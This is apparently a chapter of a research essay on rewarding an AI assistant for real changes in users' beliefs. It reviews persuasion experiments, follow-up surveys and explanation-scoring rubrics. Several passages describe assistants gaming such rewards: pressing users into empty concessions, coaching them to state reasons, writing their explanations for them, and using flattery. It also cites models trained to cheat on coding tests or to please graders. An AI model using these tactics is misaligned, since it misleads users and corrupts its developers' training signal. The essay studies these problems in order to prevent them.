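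To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its grader gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

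Nobody seems to have tried this with a belief-revision reward, but it could work. In one copy's documents, graders would reward asking users whether they have changed their minds, while the developer would prefer assistants not to ask. In the other copy's documents, these preferences would be reversed. If the first copy asked in 60% of conversations and the second in 20%, the grader gap would be 40 percentage points. The developer would need access to the weights and should discard both copies afterwards. She should also run a version with no grader, in which the user's preference conflicts with the developer's, to check that the model isn't just following whatever its documents emphasise.

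A small gap wouldn't rule out gaming. A small model trained with a list of key phrases might ask for a concession in every conversation without representing a grader, and the earlier checks would be much better at catching it. A large gap would cast doubt on those checks, because a policy that can detect an audit might behave as it predicts the auditor wants. The developer would then need to repeat the counts on conversations from ordinary use, which contain fewer signs of a test.

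## Checking concessions outside the conversation and later

A private rating taken right after a conversation can reveal an empty concession, but it can't show whether a change of mind will last. The user who conceded the point about raw chicken may sincerely lower her rating that evening and be rinsing chicken again a month later. To find out, the developer has to ask her again later, in a setting that doesn't remind her of the assistant.

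### The follow-up procedure

1. Before the assistant's first message, the user writes down her claim and gives it a baseline rating.
2. A program randomly assigns her either to discuss the claim with the assistant or to have a conversation of similar length about something unrelated.
3. Straight after the conversation, she privately rates the claim again.
4. A few weeks later, a sender with no visible connection to the assistant, such as a survey company, asks her to rate the claim once more. The wording is exactly the same, and the claim appears among questions on other subjects.
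5. If the claim has practical consequences, the developer also measures behaviour. A survey about cooking could ask how she prepared her last chicken, though direct observation is better where it is possible.

The best model for this procedure is a door-to-door canvassing experiment by Broockman and Kalla (2016), *Durably reducing transphobia*. They invited 68,378 registered voters in South Florida to an online survey, which they presented as the first in a series. They then randomly assigned the 1,825 respondents to receive a visit about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about 10 minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to use that experience to imagine what transgender people face.

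Across both groups, 501 people came to the door. The researchers emailed them further surveys after 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months. Each survey contained dozens of unrelated questions, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had connected it with the visit. People who had discussed transgender people felt about 10 points more warmly towards them than the recycling group did, and were more accepting in every survey, including the last.

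### Demand effects, repeated questions and drop-out

A *demand effect* occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The separate sender and the unrelated questions protect against this error. The unrelated conversation doesn't remove it, because only users who heard the assistant's argument have a hint about the desired answer. Demand effects may also fade with time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) still detected an effect of AI persuasion on political attitudes 5 to 10 months later. They argue that people who had only been trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to show such an effect.

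Asking the same question repeatedly causes other errors. A user may remember her earlier answer and repeat it, or the question may make her think about a subject she would otherwise have ignored. The control group rates its claims on the same dates, so errors common to both groups cancel out. But if the assistant's users lower their ratings straight after the conversation, some may repeat the lower number later to stay consistent. The developer can test for this by skipping the immediate rating for a random half of the users and comparing the two halves a month later.

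Keeping the original wording prevents a change in the question from looking like a change of mind, but the conversation may change how a user understands the words. In the first two follow-up surveys, Broockman and Kalla's two groups gave similar support to a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the group that had discussed recycling didn't know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had defined for the other group. Once the researchers defined it for everyone in the survey, the group that had discussed transgender people was 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3. If a developer must reword a question, she should reword it for both groups and compare them only on the new version.

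Drop-out matters because the people who stop answering may differ from those who continue. Of the 501 people who came to the door, 385 (77%) answered the three-month survey. One remedy is to assume that missing people never changed their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue about political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. About 2% to 4% of participants left before giving a final rating, and the main results held when the researchers repeated their analyses using those people's starting ratings in place of the missing ones.

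Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used another method, Lee bounds. The researcher removes the highest final ratings from the group with less drop-out until both groups have lost the same share of people, calculates the effect, then repeats the process removing the lowest ratings instead. The two results give a range for the effect, assuming that being in the group with less drop-out made no one more likely to leave. In this study, AI persuaders were more persuasive than human persuaders across the whole range.

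### How long do changes last?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered their particular reasons with evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. According to corrected data they released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers, whose belief fell by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later, but the evidence for this comes only from the first of the two experiments, a smaller sample of 748 participants.

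Political persuasion seems to fade faster. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

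A developer therefore can't estimate lasting change by applying a standard discount to the immediate change. The studies differ in subject and method as well as delay, and nobody has established which difference matters most. If the reward is meant for lasting change, she needs a follow-up on the kinds of claims her own users discuss.

She may also want to know whether users have become better at judging new claims. In the four-week study by Rani and colleagues, discussing news items with a chatbot improved participants' accuracy on those items by 21% on average. But when participants judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. Still, a user can keep a corrected belief for months without getting better at spotting other false claims.

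### What people do

Behaviour is imperfect evidence of a changed belief because it can have other causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people in the UK to sign real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

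The researchers then checked whether the conversations that most increased support for a petition also most increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but other results also suggest that the two outcomes have different causes. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for increasing support but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Support rose mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Many of the signatures therefore probably came from people acting on a view they already held.

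A change in behaviour straight after a conversation can also be as short-lived as a polite concession. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect. A developer should report behaviour alongside the private ratings, with its own control group and follow-up, and should not treat it as a more accurate measure of the same thing.

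### Following up 400 concessions

In an example with invented numbers, each user writes down a claim, and the assistant argues against it. The developer decides in advance that a fall of at least 15 points from the user's baseline rating of the claim counts as a change of mind. Of 1,500 users who talk to the assistant, 600 concede. Four weeks later, 400 of these 600 answer the follow-up survey, and 120 still rate their claim at least 15 points below the baseline.

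That is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/400) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

Another 600 users had an unrelated conversation. Of the 400 who answered the follow-up, 40 (10%) had also moved at least 15 points in the same direction. The assistant therefore accounts for about 20 of the 30 percentage points. The margin of error on this difference is larger, at 5.4 points, because the control figure is also uncertain.

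The 200 users who conceded but never answered could change this result. If the developer assumes that none of them changed their minds, 120 of 600 did, or 20%. The same assumption lowers the control figure to 40 of 600, or 6.7%, and leaves a difference of about 13 percentage points.

Subtracting the control figure also isn't quite fair, even if everyone answers, because the program assigned conversations at random but users decided whether to concede. Those who did may have held their views more loosely, so more than 10% of them might have drifted anyway. Broockman and Kalla avoided a similar problem because the recycling visits showed which members of the control group would come to the door, but an unrelated conversation can't show which users would have conceded.

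It is safer to compare everyone assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to the control conversation. Suppose 600 of the users who didn't concede also answer the follow-up, and 72 of them have changed their minds. Then 192 of the assistant's 1,000 respondents have changed their minds, or 19.2%, compared with 10% of the controls, so the assistant changed the minds of about 9 in every 100 users. If this difference had been close to zero, the 20-point difference among conceding users would probably have come from which users concede rather than from the assistant's effect on them.

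### Correcting a fast detector

A developer can't wait four weeks to score every training conversation, but she can use a follow-up sample to correct a detector that works immediately. Suppose the detector can tell whether a user who concedes gives a reason in their own words. The table divides the 400 concessions by whether the user gave such a reason.

| Concession | Users | Still changed after four weeks | Minus 10% drift |
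|---|---|---|---|
| With a reason | 160 | 72 (45%) | 35 points |
| Without a reason | 240 | 48 (20%) | 10 points |

The detector could now give a reward of 0.35 for a concession with a reason and 0.10 for one without, instead of 1 for every concession. The average reward would be (160 × 0.35 + 240 × 0.10)/400 = 0.20, which matches the 20 points attributable to the assistant. With a larger sample, the developer could train a model to predict lasting change from many features of the transcript.

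But the assistant now has an incentive to get users to state reasons. It might write, "Most people find the point about splashing the most convincing. What convinced you?" Suppose that after further training, 320 of 400 conceding users give a reason, but only 80 of those 320 (25%) still differ from their baseline after four weeks. Subtracting drift leaves 15 points. Concessions without a reason are still worth 10 points.

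average payment = 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

actual average value = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14

The average reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, while the lasting change per concession has fallen from 0.20 to 0.14. The correction was accurate for the policy that produced the sample, but training changed the relationship between stated reasons and lasting change.

Follow-up results also arrive late. A training run as short as ToMAP's would end weeks before a four-week survey did. The developer should collect a new sample whenever the mix of concessions changes. She can also check immediate private ratings. If users who give reasons stop changing those ratings, she can tell that the correction is no longer valid without waiting a month.

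### When saying it leads to believing it

A follow-up can also confirm a change of mind that the concession itself caused. In 1978, the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked people to describe a man to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. The participants slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their memories and impressions of the man later shifted in the same direction, which is called the *saying-is-believing* effect.

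A user who says "you've changed my mind" to be polite might similarly come to believe it, especially if the assistant asks her to explain why. In the choice-blindness experiments, people who explained a false answer shifted further than those who only confirmed it. Her concession would then pass the follow-up, even though she changed her mind only after saying she had. But politeness may trigger the effect only weakly. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues found that the effect appeared when people adapted their message to reach a shared view with the listener, but not when they had an outside motive such as a payment.

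Broockman and Kalla's canvassers ended each conversation by asking voters whether and how it had changed their minds. This question may have encouraged voters to think or committed them to an answer. The experiment tested the conversation as a whole, so it can't show how much that question contributed.

A developer can test the effect of asking users whether they have changed their minds by giving all users the same arguments and asking only a random half. If that half's views have changed more after a month, asking had an effect beyond that of the arguments. The developer would still have to find out whether asking made users think or made them feel committed to their answers.

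### Lasting change can rest on bad reasons

Even if the procedure so far shows that a user sincerely changed her mind and that the change lasted, she may have changed it for bad reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard version had similar effects. According to the researchers' automated fact-check, about 91% of the theories were false.

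Participants gave these ratings outside the chat, so both kinds of change would have passed as real in a comparison with private reports. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The researchers corrected the false claims straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. But the false memories and altered political opinions, which also formed without good reasons, were still present after a week.

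Results from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give no reason to use the durability of a change of mind as a measure of how carefully someone thought. A lasting change could be some evidence of careful thought, since laboratory studies have found that attitudes last longer when people have actively thought about a message. Broockman and Kalla designed their conversation around these findings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expected the same theory to count against their AI persuaders, which sent messages of about 300 words almost instantly and so gave people little chance to think of objections. The AI models' effects should then have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but 14% of the AI effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect, though both shares are imprecise.

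The same study suggests that people are poor at noticing bad evidence. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

A more informative test is to correct the assistant's false claims and then ask users to rate their belief again. If a change disappears once the user learns which claims were false, it probably depended on those claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran this test after the version without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In a later experiment with newer models, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories, but the effect of arguing against them persisted.

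This test misses arguments that mislead by presenting only some of the true facts. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. When it argued against the theories, it lowered belief by about 11 points, much the same as before. The instruction helped considerably, but a conversation could still have been misleading even if a fact-checker had approved every sentence.

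Rewarding the assistant for changes in private ratings wouldn't solve the problem either, because it can also favour less accurate arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change participants' beliefs, without using concessions. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

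A change of mind that fades may still have been a good one. A user may forget a good argument, or hear a better one for the other side and sensibly change her mind again. Rewarding durability alone would favour an assistant that made people stubborn.

### Follow-ups with simulated users

A developer can check whether a simulated user's concession lasts by changing the subject and then asking again, since she can't ask the same question next month. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's stance on a controversial claim, tried to persuade it of the opposite, and asked for its stance again. They then asked the model eight unrelated questions before asking for its stance a final time. The table shows how often the stance changed and how often the change lasted.

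| Persuasion | GPT-4.1-nano | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 69.4% | 43.9% | 75.0% |
| Evidence | 68.4% | 45.9% | 80.6% |

GPT-4.1-nano changed its stance in about half of the trials without any persuasion (first row). After an appeal to authority, it showed a lasting change in more than two thirds, so the appeal added only about 18 points. Llama-3.1-8B changed its stance more often without persuasion than with it. These are small models whose stated views are evidently unstable, and a developer who skipped the control condition would mistake much of that instability for belief revision.

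The developer should also test what the simulated user does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views and separately gave them tasks in which each available action implied a view. For example, a model asked about banning single-use plastics might have to choose between plastic utensils and an alternative. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its choices. Claude 4 Sonnet had changed more of its choices (40.0%) than its stated views (24.9%). In persuasion tests, stated views changed early, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

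A task less closely related to the claim would be a poor test. When Jeong and colleagues gave persuaded models unrelated research tasks, the models took 56% longer than in the baseline condition. But how easily a model could be persuaded didn't reliably predict how much its behaviour changed.

None of these tests reproduces the effect of a month passing in a person's life. After eight unrelated questions, the model simulating the user still has the persuasive messages in its context, word for word. If the developer deletes them, the model returns to its original state. Follow-ups with simulated users can expose unstable answers cheaply, but testing whether a change lasts requires following up with real people.

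### Consent, privacy and cost

A survey that seems unrelated to the conversation works because participants don't know its purpose, but hiding the purpose conflicts with informed consent. The developer can reduce the conflict by recruiting volunteers for a series of surveys and telling them at the start that she will explain some of the purposes only at the end. She should then explain how the surveys relate to the conversations, correct any false claims the assistant made, and let people withdraw their answers. She shouldn't send disguised surveys about private conversations to users who haven't agreed to this.

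Someone also has to link each follow-up answer to the right transcript, and a separate team should hold the key that connects them. Removing names isn't enough to make such data anonymous. Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed free text and replaced participants' identifiers before releasing their corrected data, but they warn that unusual combinations of answers might identify someone.

Transcripts labelled with lasting changes of belief are also risky because anyone who obtains them can train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because of this risk and partly because transcripts often contain personal data. A developer who follows up on concessions will collect the same kind of data, so she should decide beforehand who can use it and when to delete it.

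Most developers could afford the hypothetical study above. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute conversation would cost £3 and a five-minute follow-up £1. The 2,100 conversations would cost £6,300 and the 1,400 follow-up answers £1,400, for a total of £7,700 in participant payments, or about £19 for each of the 400 conceding users who answered. Testing another checkpoint would cost another £7,700 and take another four weeks.

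## Rewarding the reasons behind an update

A user can sincerely report a lasting change of mind that rests on a false claim or on the assistant's confident tone. One response is to score the user's explanation instead of the concession. After the conversation, she says what she now thinks, which consideration mattered, how it bears on her original reason for the belief, and which parts of her original view she still holds. The assistant's reward depends on how well she answers, whether or not she changed her mind.

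### The explanation rule on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView has long had a similar rule. Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019), in *What Gets Echoed?*, quote it as requiring "an explanation of the change" with every delta. Readers can compare that explanation with what the poster thought before, because posters also have to set out their reasoning in at least 500 characters when they start a discussion, as *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) describes.

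DeltaBot awards a delta automatically when a user signals one, according to *Change My Frame* (2024). It rejects deltas in very short comments and asks for an explanation, but only a reader can tell whether a longer comment contains an explanation or just padding.

Good explanations on the forum contain much more information than the delta alone. In one that Atkinson and colleagues reproduce, the poster had argued that most hit artists are bad musicians, partly because their songs are repetitive and often written by other people. A commenter replied that people use music for different purposes, such as dancing or having something on at a dinner party. The poster awarded a delta and said they had never thought about this. They also accepted that artists don't have to write their own songs, though they still appreciated it when artists did. In this explanation, the poster identified the new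 consideration, returned to one of their original reasons and kept part of their old view.

An explanation can also show that a user's view changed very little. The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes a poster who wanted hospitals to admit overweight people by force, as they do some people with anorexia. A commenter pointed out that hospitals respond to immediate danger, which is less common in overweight people. The poster awarded a delta but wrote that this addressed "a small part of what I've been thinking".

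### A scoring rubric

To use explanations as a reward, the developer needs a record of the user's original view, so the user writes down her claim and her main reason for it before the assistant's first message. After the conversation, every user answers the same question on a private form: "What do you think about this now, and why?" A judge scores the answer out of 10.

| Item | Points | What earns full marks |
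|---|---|---|
| Present view | 1 | Says clearly what she now thinks of her original claim |
| Consideration | 2 | Names an accurate and relevant point from the conversation, in her own words |
| Link | 3 | Explains how that point bears on the reason she gave beforehand |
| Limits | 2 | Says which part of her old view she keeps, or which opposing point she finds hard to answer |
| Own contribution | 2 | Adds a relevant example or consequence that the assistant didn't supply |

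The exact points are a matter of judgement. The link gets the most because it is hard to write without thinking about both the old reason and the new point.

Suppose a user writes beforehand, "You should rinse raw chicken because it gets the germs off, and the bits of bone." The assistant answers as it did in the first chicken conversation, about splashing and thorough cooking. Here are three answers the user might give on the form.

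| Answer | View | Consideration | Link | Limits | Own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ok, you're right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "You're right, rinsing removes few bacteria and tends to splash them around the sink." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I rinsed it to get the germs off, but they just end up in the sink, where I wash the salad. Cooking kills what's on the meat, so I'll stop. I still want the bits of bone off, but I can use kitchen paper." | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

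A concession detector would probably give all three answers the same reward. The second earns a point for an accurate consideration, but she has only repeated the assistant's sentence and hasn't said what she now thinks about rinsing chicken. In the third, she brings up salad and kitchen paper, which the assistant never mentioned, so she must have done some of the thinking herself.

### A refusal can score just as well

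Now suppose the mother who wants primary schools to stop setting homework gives her son's nightly tears over worksheets as her reason. The assistant argues that short practice helps children remember what they have learned. She writes:

"I still think they should stop. I can see that practice helps you remember things, but he's so tired by then that he isn't remembering anything, he's just crying. I don't have a good answer for children who'd do nothing at home otherwise. Maybe the school could give them a quiet half hour before they leave."

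She hasn't changed her mind, but she gets 10 points because she states her view, addresses the assistant's argument, explains why it doesn't outweigh her reason, admits a difficulty and suggests an alternative. But a refusal doesn't earn points just for containing a reason. If the chicken user had written that she would keep rinsing because cold water kills germs, she would get only the point for stating her view.

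To see how this affects the incentive, let p be the share of users who change their minds, a their average score and b the average score of everyone else, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The assistant's average reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If p rises by 0.10 and the averages a and b stay the same, the reward rises by 0.10 × (a − b). With a at 0.7 and b at 0.5, that is 0.02, compared with 0.10 under a reward that gives 1 for each change of mind. If the assistant wears down ten users in every hundred until they write "ok, you're right", ten scores of about 0.5 become zeros and the reward falls by about 0.05.

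Some incentive to change minds remains whenever a is larger than b. This could happen because users who have changed their minds have more to write about, or because judges are more generous to people who agree with the assistant. The developer should measure both averages, because a large gap would bring back much of the original problem.

MASP's judge also scored reasoning, but it didn't ask the simulated user to explain anything.

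### What changed people's minds in *Just the Facts*

Scoring reasons is worthwhile only if reasons change minds and people can describe those reasons reasonably well. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) offer evidence on both points in *Just the Facts*. They varied their earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs one feature at a time to see which features mattered.

Participants described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A model turned this into a single statement, which the participants rated from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

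| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 10.9 points |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| 1 | Participants' own evidence left out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
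| 1 | First rating taken before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard one. The researchers couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may have smaller effects. The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

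Two of the versions are relevant to the rubric. In one, the researchers left the evidence out of the rated statement because they worried that participants who gave up a piece of evidence but still believed the theory might otherwise appear to have changed their minds more than they had. This didn't reduce the effect. In the other, participants set out their evidence before the first rating, which made no detectable difference. That is some reassurance for a developer who wants users to write down their reasons first.

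Costello and colleagues also analyzed the AI's messages. Belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on rebutting the participant's claims or on citing sources and experts, while rapport and storytelling made no clear difference. Conversations with a greater number of specific factual claims didn't produce larger falls. But belief fell by about 1.5 points more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of claims that drew a logical inference, such as one about how many people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret. These are correlations that the researchers explored after the fact, but they fit a rubric that gives more points for connecting a fact to a belief than for listing facts.

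### How the researchers coded people's explanations

After the final rating in the first experiment, participants whose belief had fallen explained in a sentence or two what they had found persuasive. Everyone else explained why they hadn't been persuaded. GPT-4o then checked each answer for 15 features. Six were favourable to the AI, such as politeness or facts and logic, and nine were critical, such as bias or repetition. It judged one feature at a time, with instructions to answer "absent" if unsure.

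The main analysis covers 1,058 explanations and excludes conversations without evidence. People whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Among those whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22% included a criticism, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell by more.

In the conversations without evidence, only 5.2% of participants praised the AI's evidence or logic, compared with 34.5% in the other versions, and 18.1% complained of too little evidence, compared with 7.3%. People's explanations therefore reflected what the AI had told them, even though GPT-4o didn't know which version they had seen.

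Part of this difference probably comes from the questions participants were asked. Fewer people changed their minds in the conversations without evidence, so fewer of them were asked what had persuaded them. GPT-4o also had information on whether each participant's belief had fallen. A developer can avoid both problems by asking every user the same question and withholding the belief ratings from the judge.

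Costello and colleagues read the explanations that didn't fit the overall pattern and found recurring mistakes by GPT-4o. It sometimes recorded praise for the AI's evidence when a participant had mentioned evidence only to deny that there was any. It also sometimes credited people with explaining a flaw in the conspiracy theory when they had just restated the theory. The same mistakes in scoring the rubric would give points for considerations the user never weighed, so people should check a sample of the scores.

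### How an assistant could game the score

The easiest tactic is for the assistant to supply the explanation itself. After making its case, it could add, "So you rinsed chicken to remove germs, but now you know they end up in the sink, where you might wash salad. You can still wipe off bits of bone with kitchen paper." A user could then earn a high score by repeating this on the form.

Subtracting points for copied words would be unfair, because people reuse words when they explain something. Atkinson and colleagues studied about 36,000 explanations from r/ChangeMyView and found that 59.8% of their words, or roughly 48 words in an average explanation of about 80, already appeared in the original post or the persuasive comment.

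The judge should instead compare ideas, and give the points for the link and for the user's own contribution only if the assistant hadn't already made the same connection. If the third answer about chicken copied a summary the assistant had supplied, it would lose both sets of points and score 5 instead of 10.

The restriction also penalises good explanations. A helpful assistant should often tell a user how a fact bears on her reason, particularly if the subject is difficult or she might otherwise make someone ill. The assistant could increase its reward by withholding that connection and leaving her to work it out.

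A *transfer question* can reduce this problem by asking the user to apply her reason to a case that nobody mentioned. For example, the form could ask whether she should rinse lettuce for a salad. If she understood that cooking makes rinsing chicken unnecessary, she can see that the argument doesn't apply to lettuce, which she will eat raw, but she may get it wrong if she only memorised that rinsing spreads germs. The developer could restore the points for the link when she answers correctly and explains why, even if the assistant spelled out the original connection.

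Transfer questions work for refusals too. On the form, the developer could ask the mother about an hour of piano practice every evening. This question has no correct answer, but a judge can assess whether she applies her point about tiredness consistently or explains why piano is different. The developer should choose the question after the conversation, from a large set that the assistant can't see. Otherwise, the assistant might learn in training to give users the answers.

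An assistant could also ask users during the conversation what convinced them and what they still disagree with. This may help users think, but it also lets the assistant rehearse the private form with them. If the reward depends only on that form, the assistant isn't directly rewarded for what users say in the chat. Rehearsal can still improve their later answers on the form, so the transfer question is useful here too.

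### Fluent users and unreliable judges

Some users are much better than others at explaining themselves in writing. If one user's explanations would score 8 after almost any conversation and another's would score 3, the assistant gets more reward for talking to the first user, regardless of what the assistant contributes. Given the chance, it might steer towards subjects on which users are articulate, or put more effort into conversations with users who write well.

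With simulated users, a developer can largely cancel this difference by comparing several conversations that start from the same user and claim. A real user can't have the same first conversation several times, so the developer could instead predict each user's score from what the user wrote before the conversation, and reward the assistant for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The developer should also tell judges to ignore spelling, grammar and length, and let users answer aloud. These measures wouldn't completely remove the disadvantage for someone who understands an argument but can't put it into words.

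Judges can be biased by their own opinions and by knowing which side the assistant took. They may read an agreement as thoughtful and an equally good refusal as stubborn. One remedy is to use two judges. The first reads the transcript and marks which ideas in the user's explanation came from the assistant. An editor then removes phrases such as "you convinced me", and the second judge scores the explanation without seeing the transcript or being told which side the assistant took. The second judge can often still guess, because an explanation usually reveals whether the user changed her mind. The developer should therefore also test judges on pairs of explanations written to be equally good, one for each side of a claim.

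People who agree on a rubric may still apply it differently. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 798 of the forum's users about its rules and about comments reported for breaking them. Four of the five rules each had support from more than 70% of users. Yet the estimated correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions on the comments was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Reported comments probably include many difficult cases, but the explanations that an AI assistant's users give for changing their minds will too.

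Model judges would be cheaper and may overlook different things. When Chen and colleagues compared models with the people who had awarded deltas, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals. Though that study examined persuasive arguments rather than explanations, a model judge might also undervalue a reason such as "I thought about how my sister felt when it happened to her".

### People may not know why they changed their minds

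A more fundamental objection is that even an honest and articulate user may be wrong about her reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it might have mattered, almost all of them said no.

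In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They usually said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended answers they had never given, also suggest this.

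This allows a reward based on reasons to be gamed in a way that the rubric can't detect. Suppose an assistant changes a user's mind mainly through flattery, but also gives her a sound argument about splashing. She sincerely names the argument as her reason, connects it to her earlier belief and answers the transfer question correctly. The assistant gets full marks, and training reinforces the flattery along with the argument.

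Nisbett and Wilson's examples involve influences that people had little reason to notice, such as the position of a pair of stockings. An argument in a conversation is easier to notice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on thoughts they were attending to, especially at the time or soon afterwards. That is a good reason to ask the user right after the conversation what she thought about the argument, as well as why she changed her mind.

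An experiment can test whether the reasons users name have the effect they claim. Suppose 30 of every 100 users change their minds, and 18 of them name splashing as the reason. The developer has the assistant leave out the point about splashing for a randomly chosen half of new users. If 28 of every 100 users in that half still change their minds, the point raised the number by only about 2 in 100, far fewer than the 18 who named it. Some of the 18 could still be right, because another argument might have convinced them if they hadn't heard that one. But a gap this large would be good reason to look for other causes, such as flattery.

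*Just the Facts* comes close to this test for a whole category of reasons. Participants mostly said facts and logic had changed their minds, and belief fell much less when the AI had to argue without them. Their explanations were therefore roughly right for the group as a whole, but they may not be right for each person. One participant's belief that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs fell from 85 to 10 in a conversation without evidence, in which the AI talked about how stories grow as people retell them.

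A developer could reasonably defend the score as a measure of understanding, on the grounds that whether the user now has a good reason matters more than what changed their mind. Someone who was flattered into dropping a false belief, but can explain why it is false and apply the explanation to a new case, is better off than someone who can only say that the assistant was right. However, the score doesn't measure genuine revision, which requires that the reasons caused the change, because an individual user's explanation can't establish that they did.

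It is also unclear how to use the score in training with simulated users, because a language model can write a detailed, well-linked explanation on request whether or not the beliefs it is simulating have changed. The developer would first have to show that the simulated user writes good explanations after good arguments and poor ones after empty arguments, and that people do the same.

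## Changing the training so that empty concessions stop paying

Scoring users' explanations changes what users have to produce before the assistant gets any reward. A developer can also change where she measures belief, penalise the tactics that produce empty concessions, or limit how strongly training optimises for the reward. Each option has drawbacks, and each leaves the assistant some way to get reward without users really changing their minds.

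### Measuring belief where the policy can't see it

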